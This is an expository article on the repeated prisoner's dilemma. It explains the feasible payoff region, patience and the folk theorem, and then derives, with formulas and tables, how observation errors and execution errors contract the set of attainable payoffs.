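# How observation errors and execution errors shrink the payoffs attainable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

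## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, its payoff region and the two kinds of error

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most accounts credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of the prisoners for an audience of psychologists. In his story, two suspects are held in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each of them freedom for confessing against the other.

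The prisoner's dilemma is most interesting when it is repeated, because players who will meet again can reward and punish each other. Economists use the repeated game to study cartels and long business relationships, and biologists use it to study how animals come to trade favours. In these relationships, players also misread each other and make mistakes in their own moves, and such errors usually shrink the range of payoffs that two players can reach. The loss is easiest to work out by starting from a game without errors.

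### The game and its numbers

A single round has four possible payoffs. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T, the "temptation". Two cooperators get R each, the "reward", and two defectors get P each, the "punishment". A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the "sucker's" payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Writers on the repeated game usually also assume that 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating in every round than by taking turns exploiting each other.

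Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, use the payoffs T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. These satisfy both conditions, since T > R > P > S and 2R = 2 is greater than T + S = 1. The table below shows player X's payoffs.

| | Y cooperates | Y defects |
|---|---|---|
| **X cooperates** | R = 1 | S = −0.5 |
| **X defects** | T = 1.5 | P = 0 |

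With these payoffs, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and would rather have a red one, Rose has a red cap and would rather have a blue one, and each can keep the cap or give it away. Suppose each values their own cap at 0.5 and the other's at 1.5. Relative to the starting point, a swap leaves each of them 1 better off, and a person who gives and gets nothing back is 0.5 worse off. A prisoner's dilemma can be split into a fixed loss for the cooperator and a fixed gain for the other player only if T + S = R + P. The gain from defecting is then the same whether or not the other player cooperates, and here it is 0.5.

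If two players play the game once, each gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own action.

### Which average payoffs are feasible

When the two players meet repeatedly, we can plot X's long-run average payoff on the horizontal axis and Y's on the vertical. The four outcomes of a round are then the points (0, 0) for mutual defection, (1, 1) for mutual cooperation, (−0.5, 1.5) when X alone cooperates and (1.5, −0.5) when Y alone cooperates. Straight lines joining neighbouring points form a quadrilateral, here a rhombus whose longer diagonal slopes downward. This figure and its interior are the feasible payoff set, which contains every pair of averages that some joint behaviour can produce, whether or not the players have any reason to behave that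 way. Its area is (T − S)(R − P), which is 2 here.

On each edge, one player always takes the same action. If X always cooperates, the payoffs in every round are either (1, 1) or (−0.5, 1.5), so the average payoffs lie on the upper edge between those two corners. Mamiya and Ichinose give that edge as x + 3y = 4, where x and y are the two players' average payoffs. If X always defects, the averages lie on the opposite edge, x + 3y = 0. Swapping the players gives the other two edges, 3x + y = 4 and 3x + y = 0.

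Nothing the players do can take their average payoffs outside this figure. Each round lands on one of the four corners, so the long-run average is a mixture of the corners, weighted by how often each occurs. A strategy can change only these weights, however long, random or dependent on past play it is. For the upper edge, x + 3y equals 4 at two of the corners and 0 at the other two, so no mixture can exceed 4. The same check works for the remaining edges.

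Conversely, players can reach every point inside the region by choosing the weights. If X and Y both cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds X defects while Y cooperates, X averages 1.25 and Y averages 0.25. If they strictly take turns exploiting each other, each averages 0.5, which lies halfway between the origin and (1, 1). The condition 2R > T + S puts mutual cooperation beyond the line that joins the two exploitation corners. If 2R were less than T + S, (R, R) would fall behind that line, the region would become a triangle, and taking turns would beat mutual cooperation.

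### Patience

A long-run average gives the thousandth round the same weight as the first, but real players seldom do. The usual remedy is a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can also be read as the probability that there is a next round, which leads to the same arithmetic. A player's average payoff is then (1 − δ) times the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by δ once for every earlier round. With δ = 0.9, the first round counts for 0.1, the second for 0.09 and the third for 0.081. The weights add up to 1, so the discounted average is still a mixture of the four corners and stays inside the payoff region. The order of outcomes now matters a little. When two players with δ = 0.9 take turns exploiting each other, the one who defects first averages about 0.55 and the other about 0.45.

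Manea (2016) notes in *Repeated Games* that the bound assumes both players discount at the same rate. Suppose X cares almost only about the first round and Y almost only about the distant future. X could defect once while Y cooperates, then cooperate forever while Y defects, and each would get a discounted average payoff close to 1.5. Trading payoffs over time in this way would take them well outside the rhombus. The standard model rules this out by giving both players the same δ.

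Manea also reports Sorin's 1986 result that, conversely, when δ is high enough, each point in the payoff region can be attained exactly by some fixed sequence of actions. For lower δ, theorists often let the players watch a shared lottery before each round and act on its outcome.

The game must also have no last round that both players know in advance. If both know that round 100 is the last, they will defect in it, since no round follows. Then nothing they do in round 99 can affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument fails if the players don't know which round will be the last.

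### What patient players can sustain

A player who always defects gets 1.5 or 0 in each round and so never averages less than 0. The other player can hold the average down to 0 by always defecting as well. So each player can secure P alone, and no equilibrium of the repeated game can give anyone less. P is the player's minmax or reservation payoff. In the example, this rules out the two triangles of the rhombus in which one player averages below 0. The remaining region has corners at (0, 0), (4/3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 4/3) and two thirds of the original area.

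How much of that remainder can self-interested players actually reach? The simplest strategy for reaching its best corner is grim trigger: cooperate at first, and go on cooperating until someone defects, then defect for ever. John Nash had sketched it in his comments on a draft of Flood's 1952 report. Suppose both players follow it. Continued cooperation gives each an average of 1. A player who defects takes 1.5 in that round and 0 in every round afterwards, for an average of 1.5(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

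1 ≥ 1.5(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

For general payoffs the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). The comparison is the same in every later round, so it needs to be made only once. If δ is the chance of another round, a value of 1/3 means that the players expect to meet 1.5 times. The threat is credible because once both have switched to defection, neither gains by switching back alone. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if neither player can gain by deviating alone after any history, including histories the players never expected. No punishment can push a player's payoff below 0, so no other strategy can sustain permanent cooperation when δ is below 1/3.

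The same threat also supports many outcomes other than full cooperation. Suppose a shared lottery tells the players what to do in each round, and a player who obeys it can expect an average of v per round from the next round on. When the lottery tells that player to cooperate, defecting gains 0.5 at once but forfeits v per round thereafter. Obeying is worthwhile if δv ≥ 0.5(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2v). With v = 1, the threshold is 1/3, as before. The uneven payoff pair (1.25, 0.25) needs a δ of at least 2/3, because the player receiving 0.25 has less to lose, and a pair that gave one player only 0.1 would need about 0.83. The threshold approaches 1 as v falls towards 0, but for any v above 0 it stays below 1.

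By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players of this game can sustain, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them more than P. It is called a folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists in the 1950s before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved it for every two-player game with discounting. Their proof needs punishments that last a set number of rounds and start again if a player fails to carry them out, because in some games punishing hurts the punisher. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is both the harshest punishment and an equilibrium of the single round, so a simpler theorem of James Friedman's is enough. In that theorem, players respond to a deviation by playing the one-round equilibrium for ever.

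The theorem does not predict cooperation. Permanent defection is an equilibrium at every δ, and patient players can sustain nearly every payoff between that of permanent defection and (1, 1). The set of equilibrium payoffs can also change abruptly with δ. Fudenberg and Maskin give a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium for any δ below 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 many others appear, including full cooperation.

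Whether a pair of payoffs is feasible depends only on the game's four payoffs, so (1, 1) is feasible even for two players who care nothing for the future. The equilibrium payoff set consists of the feasible pairs produced by strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. Whether a pair belongs to this set also depends on how patient the players are and what they can see of each other. Everything above assumes perfect monitoring, meaning that the players see each other's actions exactly.

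### Two ways to go wrong

In an observation error, a player acts as intended but the other player receives a wrong signal. A signal is what one player sees of the other's action, either "good" or "bad". For example, two friends in different countries agree to post each other a parcel every month. If the courier loses a parcel, the sender has cooperated, but the recipient sees the same thing as if the friend had sent nothing. The recipient can also mistake an unlabelled parcel from an aunt for the friend's in a month when the friend sent none. The observation error rate, η, is the probability that a given player's signal of the other's action is wrong.

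In another month the friend packs the parcel, means to post it, and leaves it on a train. The friend intended to cooperate but defected, which is an execution error. The execution error rate, e, is the probability that a player does the opposite of what they intended. Mamiya and Ichinose call observation errors "perception errors" and execution errors "implementation errors".

If a parcel is lost in the post, which is an observation error, the two friends disagree about whether it was sent, and neither knows that they disagree. If one friend forgets to post it, which is an execution error, they can agree that nothing was sent but still disagree about why. Models differ in whether players notice their own execution errors. Robert Sugden studied players who do notice, and who can therefore make up for their errors with extra cooperation later.

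If X cooperates and receives 1 when Y cooperates but −0.5 when Y defects, X can tell from the payoff what Y did, so an observation error would not mislead X. Modellers avoid this problem by letting the payoff a player receives in a round, the realised payoff, depend only on the player's own action and own signal. The parcel example fits this assumption, since a parcel lost in the post is worth no more to the person waiting than one that nobody sent. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, calls the assumption "observed own payoffs". The expected payoff of a pair of actions is then the average of the realised payoffs over the signals that might arrive.

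Who sees the signal also matters. With public monitoring, both players see the same noisy signal, as the friends would if they relied on one tracking page that is sometimes wrong. In Wolitzky's example, firms each choose how much to produce and then all see the market price, which depends on their output and on a random shock to demand. With private monitoring, each player has a noisy signal that the other cannot see. The doorstep is private in this sense, and so are the sales figures of a firm that suspects its rivals of secretly cutting prices. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributes the mathematical difficulty of the private case to the players' lack of common information. Execution errors can occur even under perfect monitoring, where both players see exactly what each of them did but not what the other meant to do.

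For a given error rate, whether signals are public or private greatly affects which feasible payoffs the players can sustain, but it doesn't change the feasible set itself, which depends only on expected payoffs.

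## How misread actions change expected payoffs and contract the region

The feasible set depends only on expected payoffs, so we can find the effect of observation errors by averaging payoffs over the signals that may follow each pair of actions. In the running example, two players who always cooperate, and who misread each other one time in ten, average 0.85 each instead of 1. Two players who always defect average 0.15 each instead of 0, because each sometimes receives a good signal, and the payoff that goes with it, even though the other defected. Errors lower the payoff of mutual cooperation and raise that of mutual defection, so the feasible set contracts.

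### Signals, errors and realised payoffs

Sekiguchi (1997) studied a model of observation errors in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*. Later writers adopted it, including Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, and Mamiya and Ichinose. Signals are private, and a player's realised payoff depends only on their own action and signal. A cooperator gets R with a good signal and S with a bad one, and a defector gets T with a good signal and P with a bad one. If the signals are always right, this is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

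*On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Sekiguchi, 2000) gives two settings in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and what it observes. In the first, firms can secretly undercut one another and see only their own sales, and each firm's profit depends only on its own price and sales. In the second, traders barter goods and care about the quality of what they receive. A supplier who makes an effort is likely to produce good quality, but careful work occasionally turns out badly and careless work occasionally turns out well.

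In each round, the probability that only X misreads the other player's action is ε, and the probability that only Y does is also ε. Both misread with probability ξ, so neither does with probability 1 − 2ε − ξ. A player can misread alone or in the same round as the other, so each player's observation error rate is η = ε + ξ.

Suppose X cooperates and Y defects. Four things can happen:

| Who misreads | Probability | X sees | Y sees | X gets | Y gets |
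|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 − 2ε − ξ | bad | good | S = −0.5 | T = 1.5 |
| Only X | ε | good | good | R = 1 | T = 1.5 |
| Only Y | ε | bad | bad | S = −0.5 | P = 0 |
| Both | ξ | good | bad | R = 1 | P = 0 |

X gets S in the first and third rows, whose probabilities add up to 1 − η, and R in the other two, whose probabilities add up to η. X's expected payoff is therefore (1 − η)S + ηR. Y gets T with probability 1 − η and P with probability η.

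In a single round, misreadings can produce payoffs outside the error-free region. If only X misreads, the pair of payoffs is (1, 1.5), which no pair of actions yields when signals are accurate. Two cooperators who misread each other get −0.5 each. Over many rounds, the players' average payoffs approach the expected payoffs.

The expected payoffs depend on ε and ξ only through their sum, η. Suppose η = 0.1. If the players' errors are independent, both err in the same round with probability 0.01, so ξ = 0.01 and ε = 0.09. If the players always err together, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0. If they never do, ξ = 0 and ε = 0.1. The expected payoffs, and so the region, are the same in all three cases. Correlation between the errors does affect how much a player can infer from their own signal about what the other has seen, which matters when they try to enforce cooperation. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) tested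 in an experiment whether people can use this correlation. Both players saw the signals, but each player's payoff still depended on their own action and the signal about the other's.

### The four expected payoffs

Repeating the calculation for each pair of actions gives four formulas, in which the subscript E stands for "expected":

R_E = (1 − η)R + ηS

S_E = (1 − η)S + ηR

T_E = (1 − η)T + ηP

P_E = (1 − η)P + ηT

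Misreadings mix R with S and T with P because they change the signal but not the player's own action. At η = 0 the formulas reduce to the original payoffs.

Hao and colleagues write the same formulas for a game rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0, with T = 1 + G and S = −L. G is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and L is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Then R_E = 1 − (1 + L)η and P_E = (1 + G)η. Each misreading lowers a player's payoff by 1 + L in a cooperating pair and raises it by 1 + G in a defecting pair. In the running example G and L are both 0.5, so both amounts are 1.5.

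Errors also reduce the benefit that a player's cooperation brings to the other player within a round. Cooperating raises the other player's chance of a good signal from 0 to 1 when signals are accurate, but only from η to 1 − η when there are errors. The benefit is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2η: R_E − S_E = (1 − 2η)(R − S) and T_E − P_E = (1 − 2η)(T − P). In the example, it falls from 1.5 to 1.2 at η = 0.1 and to 0.6 at η = 0.3.

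The gain from defecting does not shrink in this way. Against a cooperator, it is T_E − R_E = (1 − η)(T − R) + η(P − S), a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is positive at every error rate. The same holds for P_E − S_E, the gain from defecting against a defector. In the example, both gains stay at exactly 0.5. A player who cooperates still gives up 0.5 for certain, while the other player becomes less likely to receive the benefit as the error rate rises.

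| η | R_E | S_E | T_E | P_E | Area of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.35 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

### How fast the region contracts

Without errors, the players' average payoffs always lie within the region spanned by the payoff pairs of the four outcomes. With errors, a misread signal changes the payoff of its own round and may also change what the player does next. But whatever led the players to their actions in a given round, those actions yield one of four expected pairs: (R_E, R_E), (S_E, T_E), (T_E, S_E) or (P_E, P_E). The long-run average is therefore still a mixture of four points, and the effect of errors on later behaviour changes only the weights. Players can reach any such mixture by following a fixed schedule of actions and ignoring their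 signals.

Mamiya and Ichinose plot the region for the running example and find that it shrinks as the error rate rises. Without errors, the edge on which X always cooperates is x + 3y = 4. At error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it becomes x + 2.4y = 2.89, x + 1.8y = 1.96 and x + 1.2y = 1.21. The opposite edge, on which X always defects, moves from x + 3y = 0 to x + 2.4y = 0.51, x + 1.8y = 0.84 and x + 1.2y = 0.99. The two edges move closer together, and they also turn because the coefficient of y, which is the benefit of cooperation to the other player divided by its cost, falls from 3 towards 1.

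The area follows from the diagonals. One runs from (P, P) to (R, R) and the other from (S, T) to (T, S). They cross at right angles, and their lengths are √2(R − P) and √2(T − S). A quadrilateral with perpendicular diagonals has half their product as its area, which gives (R − P)(T − S). With errors, the two differences become

R_E − P_E = (1 − η)(R − P) − η(T − S)

T_E − S_E = (1 − η)(T − S) − η(R − P)

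and the new area is their product, as long as all four points are still corners of the figure. Each difference loses a fraction η of itself and, on top of that, η times the other one. The diagonal between mutual defection and mutual cooperation is the shorter of the two, so it loses proportionally more.

In the example, the area is (1 − 3η)(2 − 3η). At small error rates, each additional percentage point of error removes about 4.5% of the original area, and at η = 0.1 about two fifths of it is gone. The lost area overstates the harm to two players who already cooperate, since their expected payoff, R_E = 1 − 1.5η, is only 15% lower at η = 0.1. Much of the lost area consists of lopsided outcomes that one of the players would never have accepted.

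A player who always defects gets T_E or P_E on average in every round, so each player can secure at least P_E alone, and we can leave out outcomes that give either player less. As the error rate rises, P_E rises too, while the payoffs the players can achieve together fall. The part of the region in which both players average at least P_E therefore shrinks, from an area of 1.33 without errors to 0.69 at η = 0.1, 0.25 at η = 0.2 and about 0.02 at η = 0.3. Its share of the whole region falls from two thirds without errors to one sixth at η = 0.3.

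The contraction makes cooperation harder to sustain even for players who never act on a wrong signal. Suppose a referee announces the true actions after every round, while payoffs still depend on the signals. Grim trigger then sustains cooperation if δ is at least (T_E − R_E)/(T_E − P_E), the usual threshold with expected payoffs in place of the original ones. This threshold is 1/3 without errors and rises to about 0.42 at η = 0.1, 0.56 at η = 0.2 and 0.83 at η = 0.3. The whole increase comes from the contraction. Without the referee, players also have to punish on unreliable evidence, which lowers their payoffs further.

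### The error rate at which cooperation stops paying

R_E falls and P_E rises until they meet. Setting R_E − P_E to zero gives the threshold

η = (R − P)/(R − P + T − S)

which is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3 in the example. At that rate R_E and P_E are both 0.5, T_E is 1 and S_E is 0. The region has no area left, but it has not become a single point. It is the line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), on which the two players' payoffs always add up to 1. Cooperating costs a player 0.5 and brings the other 0.5, so whatever the players do, they can only move payoff from one to the other.

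In the notation of Hao and colleagues, mutual cooperation yields no more than mutual defection once the error rate reaches 1/(2 + G + L). This threshold is low in games where one-sided defection has large consequences. With G and L both equal to 4, for example, it is 10%. The threshold is below 1/2 in every prisoner's dilemma because T − S is always greater than R − P, so even signals that are right more often than wrong can be too unreliable for mutual cooperation to yield more than mutual defection.

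The area doesn't vanish at the threshold in every game. The example is special because T + S = R + P, which keeps the midpoint of the two exploitation corners halfway between (P_E, P_E) and (R_E, R_E) at every error rate. With the payoffs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 2/7, or about 0.29. At η = 0.2, R_E is 2.4 and T_E + S_E is 4.8, so two players who take turns exploiting each other do exactly as well as two who always cooperate. Between 0.2 and 0.29, taking turns is better, so (R_E, R_E) is no longer a corner, the region is a triangle, and the product formula for the area no longer applies. At the threshold, the region's area is still about 0.64, compared with 10 without errors.

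Mamiya and Ichinose therefore require the expected payoffs to satisfy both T_E > R_E > P_E > S_E and 2R_E > T_E + S_E. In the running example, both conditions fail at the same error rate, and the paper excludes every η of 1/3 or more.

### Why each region lies inside the last

The new region lies inside the old one if its four corners do, because the old region contains every mixture of its own points. A smaller area wouldn't prove this, since a region can shrink and shift at the same time.

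Misreadings can only lower the payoff of mutual cooperation and raise that of mutual defection, and up to the threshold R_E is at least as large as P_E. So P ≤ P_E ≤ R_E ≤ R, and both (P_E, P_E) and (R_E, R_E) lie on the original region's diagonal between (P, P) and (R, R).

The corner where X cooperates and Y defects takes more work. From the formulas,

(S_E, T_E) = (1 − η)(S, T) + η(R, P).

The new corner therefore lies on the line from the old corner (S, T) to the point (R, P), at a fraction η of the way along. The players receive (R, P) when X cooperates, Y defects and both misread. No pair of actions yields (R, P) without errors, so it remains to show that (R, P) is in the old region. It is an average of three old corners, (R, R), (T, S) and (P, P), with weights

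(P − S)/(T − S), (R − P)/(T − S) and (T − R)/(T − S).

All three weights are positive because T > R > P > S, and they add up to 1. Multiplying out confirms the average, since (P − S)R + (R − P)T + (T − R)P simplifies to R(T − S) for the first coordinate, and (P − S)R + (R − P)S + (T − R)P simplifies to P(T − S) for the second. In the example, (R, P) is (1, 0), which is a quarter of (1, 1) plus half of (1.5, −0.5) plus a quarter of (0, 0). Since (S, T) and (R, P) are both in the old region, so is every point on the line segment between them, including (S_E, T_E). Swapping the players gives the same result for the remaining corner.

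The proof above compares an error rate of η with no errors. It also works for two positive error rates, because the higher rate is equivalent to the lower one plus extra random misreading. For example, if signals are wrong with probability 0.1 and one in eight is then flipped at random, the flips make some correct signals wrong and some wrong ones correct, and the error rate becomes 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 0.2. In general, randomly flipping a share (η′ − η)/(1 − 2η) of the signals raises the error rate from η to η′. The proof then applies with the expected payoffs at η in place of T, R, P and S. As long as both rates are below the threshold, those payoffs are in the right order, so the region at η′ lies inside the region at η.

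The proof assumes that signals go wrong equally often after cooperation and after defection, as does *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000). Real errors may be lopsided, since couriers lose parcels more often than they deliver stray ones. If players misread cooperation 10% of the time and never misread defection, the expected payoffs in the example are R_E = 0.85, T_E = 1.35, P_E = 0 and S_E = −0.5, and the area falls from 2 to about 1.57. But the corner (−0.5, 1.35) lies outside the original rhombus, because every point of the rhombus satisfies 3x + y ≥ 0 and at this corner 3x + y is −0.15. X gives up 0.5 to cooperate, and one time in ten Y gets nothing for it. With symmetric errors, X would sometimes receive a false good signal in return, which would keep the corner inside.

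One-sided errors shrink the region and also shift it downwards. In the example, the new region extends outside the old one only where one player averages less than 0, which that player could avoid by always defecting. The part that both players would accept, where each averages at least 0, therefore still shrinks.

### Beyond the threshold

When η is above 1/3 in the example, P_E is greater than R_E, so both players do better under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. At η = 0.4, two defectors average 0.6 each and two cooperators average 0.4 each. Defecting is still the better choice for each player, so the conflict between individual and joint interests that defines the prisoner's dilemma disappears.

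The area then grows again, to 0.16 at η = 0.4 and 0.25 at η = 1/2, because mutual defection now gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation and the gap between them widens as η rises. At η = 1/2 a signal is equally likely to be right or wrong, so a player's expected payoff depends only on that player's own action: 0.25 for cooperating and 0.75 for defecting. The region is a square with corners at (0.25, 0.25), (0.75, 0.25), (0.75, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.75). It does not lie inside the regions for error rates just below 1/3, so the regions are nested only up to the threshold.

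Two defectors now average 0.75 each, although neither ever cooperates. The model allows this because it keeps the payoff from a good signal fixed as signals become less reliable, so a false good signal is worth as much as a real one.

### What stays fixed as errors increase

So far T, R, P and S have stayed fixed as the error rate rose. A modeller could equally well hold the expected payoffs fixed instead, and then the region does not contract.

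Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, take this second route. For each error rate they choose T, R, P and S so that T_E, R_E, P_E and S_E keep their values. Solving the formulas for R and S gives

R = [(1 − η)R_E − ηS_E]/(1 − 2η)

S = [(1 − η)S_E − ηR_E]/(1 − 2η)

and T and P follow in the same way from T_E and P_E. To keep the expected payoffs at 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, the realised payoffs have to be as follows:

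| η | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 1.19 | −0.19 | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 2.63 | 2.13 | −1.13 | −1.63 |

As the signal becomes less reliable, the difference in payoff between a good and a bad signal has to grow, from 1.5 without errors to 3.75 at η = 0.3. With that adjustment, the region keeps its area of 2 and the game remains the same prisoner's dilemma at every error rate below 1/2. Mamiya and colleagues also arrive at a threshold of 1/3 for these payoffs, using the same fraction with expected payoffs in place of realised ones. But under their convention, the threshold is the error rate from which a player can no longer fix the other's average payoff at a chosen value through strategy alone.

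Whether observation errors contract the region depends on what the errors leave unchanged. Holding realised payoffs fixed makes sense when their source does not depend on the error rate. If two friends send each other parcels and the courier becomes less reliable, a parcel that arrives is worth as much as before and a lost one is still worth nothing. If demand becomes more erratic, a firm with given prices and sales still earns the same profit. In both cases, the errors make the relationship less valuable, and the contraction measures that loss.

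Holding expected payoffs fixed suits a different question, which is how much harm poor information does by itself. If the error rate also changed expected payoffs, a fall in cooperation could come from either source. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) therefore uses the same expected payoffs in all its experimental treatments.

The second convention also fits cases in which payoffs depend on the players' actual actions and only their observations of each other are unreliable. Suppose two farms have agreed to limit how much water they pump from a shared aquifer, and each farmer checks on the other by an occasional look over the fence, which can mislead. The water level responds to what they actually pump, so a misjudgement alone doesn't change it. Errors of this kind leave the payoffs of all four action pairs unchanged, so the feasible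 set stays the same. They can still cause harm by changing the players' behaviour, because a farmer who wrongly suspects the other may start pumping more.

This case also requires that the farmers not learn their payoffs during the game, since those would reveal the other's action. The example is therefore consistent only if the water table responds too slowly for the farmers to learn anything from it in time. If they could measure it each season, even imprecisely, the measurement would be a second signal, and the model would have to include it.

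In *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* (2016), Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues make each player's realised payoff depend only on that player's own action and signal, so the payoff "conveys no more information" than these two.

Bhaskar and Obara use a single table of payoffs for the pairs of true actions, and each player observes only their own actions and a private signal. We can read the table as payoffs that accumulate unseen, or as the expected values of payoffs that arrive with the signals. Players have the same information and the same average payoffs under both readings, so if they care only about their average payoff, the same strategies are in equilibrium. The choice of reading matters only when the error rate changes, because the modeller must then decide which payoffs to hold fixed.

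The literature doesn't always hold the same payoffs fixed. In the introduction to the 2000 article, Sekiguchi describes the 1997 result as one that fixes the payoff for each action and signal and then lets the signals become almost perfect, so the game changes as the signals improve. The formal part of the same article fixes the table of expected payoffs and considers every combination of signals and realised payoffs that produces it. The difference is slight when signals are nearly perfect. With realised payoffs fixed, an error rate of 1% reduces the area in the example from 2 to 1.91. At an error rate of 10%, the region shrinks by two fifths if realised payoffs are fixed and not at all if expected payoffs are fixed.

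## How wrongly executed actions contract the region

Execution errors, unlike misreadings, change what the players do. In the running example, two players who always intend to cooperate, but who each do the opposite one time in ten, average 0.9 each. Two who always intend to defect average 0.1, because each sometimes cooperates by accident. The region contracts again, but it keeps its shape and shrinks less than it does under misreading at the same rate.

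### The payoffs of intentions

Suppose that each intended action flips to its opposite with probability e, independently of the other player's, and that payoffs depend on the actions the players actually carry out. If both intend to cooperate, both do so with probability (1 − e)². X alone defects with probability e(1 − e), Y alone defects with the same probability, and both defect with probability e². Averaging over these four cases, and over the matching cases for the other pairs of intentions, gives

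R_E = (1 − e)²R + e(1 − e)(T + S) + e²P

S_E = (1 − e)²S + e(1 − e)(R + P) + e²T

T_E = (1 − e)²T + e(1 − e)(R + P) + e²S

P_E = (1 − e)²P + e(1 − e)(T + S) + e²R

The subscript now refers to a pair of intentions. Subtracting P_E from R_E cancels the middle terms and leaves the coefficient (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. The same happens with T_E and S_E:

R_E − P_E = (1 − 2e)(R − P)

T_E − S_E = (1 − 2e)(T − S)

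Both diagonals of the region shrink by the factor 1 − 2e, so the area shrinks by (1 − 2e)².

| Error rate | R_E | S_E | T_E | P_E | Area | Area with misreading at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

The new region lies inside the original one because every round still ends at one of the original four corners, whatever the players meant to do. Any average of those corners stays within the original region.

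In the example, each corner moves a fraction 2e of the way towards the centre of the rhombus, (0.5, 0.5). All four corners meet there at e = 1/2, when a player's intention has no influence on the action. In other games, each player's payoff at the meeting point is the average of T, R, P and S, which is 2.25 with Axelrod's payoffs. Above e = 1/2 the region grows again, and at e = 0.6 it is the same as at e = 0.4, because a player who wants to cooperate can intend to defect.

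Taking turns never overtakes mutual cooperation on the way. From the formulas,

2R_E − (T_E + S_E) = (1 − 2e)[(R − P) + (1 − 2e)(R + P − T − S)].

At e = 0 this is 2R − (T + S), which is positive by assumption. Only the last bracket can be negative, and errors make it smaller, so the expression stays positive up to e = 1/2. With Axelrod's payoffs and an error rate of 0.2, two players earn a total of 5.52 if they intend to cooperate and 4.68 if they intend to take turns. If they instead misread each other's actions at that rate, the two totals are equal.

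### Why misreading does more damage

The two kinds of error differ most clearly in a game where cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5 in the running example. Intending to cooperate rather than defect raises the chance of actually cooperating from e to 1 − e, so on average it costs (1 − 2e)c and gives the other player (1 − 2e)b. The benefit stays three times the cost, and mutual cooperation stays better than mutual defection until e reaches 1/2, where all expected payoffs are equal.

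When payoffs depend on the signals players observe, misreading reduces only the benefit of cooperation, so mutual cooperation loses its advantage at η = (b − c)/(2b), which is 1/3 in the example.

An accidental defector saves the cost c, which a misread cooperator still bears. The execution-error model fits a friend who leaves a parcel on the train and gets it back from the lost property office. If the parcel is gone for good, the friend has borne the cost and nobody has benefited, so both people end up with the same payoffs as if it had been lost in the post. The feasible set depends on whether a failed act of cooperation still costs something.

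The difference in area has a simple form. At a common error rate η, misreading leaves less area than execution errors by

η(1 − η)[(T − S) − (R − P)]².

The term in square brackets equals 1 in the example, so the gap is 0.09 at an error rate of 0.1 and 0.21 at 0.3. Execution errors also preserve the region's proportions. Two thirds of the region gives both players at least P_E at every error rate below 1/2, whereas under misreading that share falls to one sixth at η = 0.3.

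The two kinds of error differ more in their effects when cooperation brings only a small surplus. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran a laboratory game in which a computer flipped intended moves with probability 1/8. In their least generous version, cooperating cost 2 points and gave the other player 3. Errors lowered the payoff of mutual cooperation from 1 to 0.875 and raised that of mutual defection from 0 to 0.125, so cooperation kept three quarters of its advantage. If players instead misread each other's moves at the same rate, and their payoffs depended on the signals they saw, the payoffs would be 0.625 and 0.375, leaving only a quarter of the advantage. Misreading at a rate of 1/6 would eliminate it.

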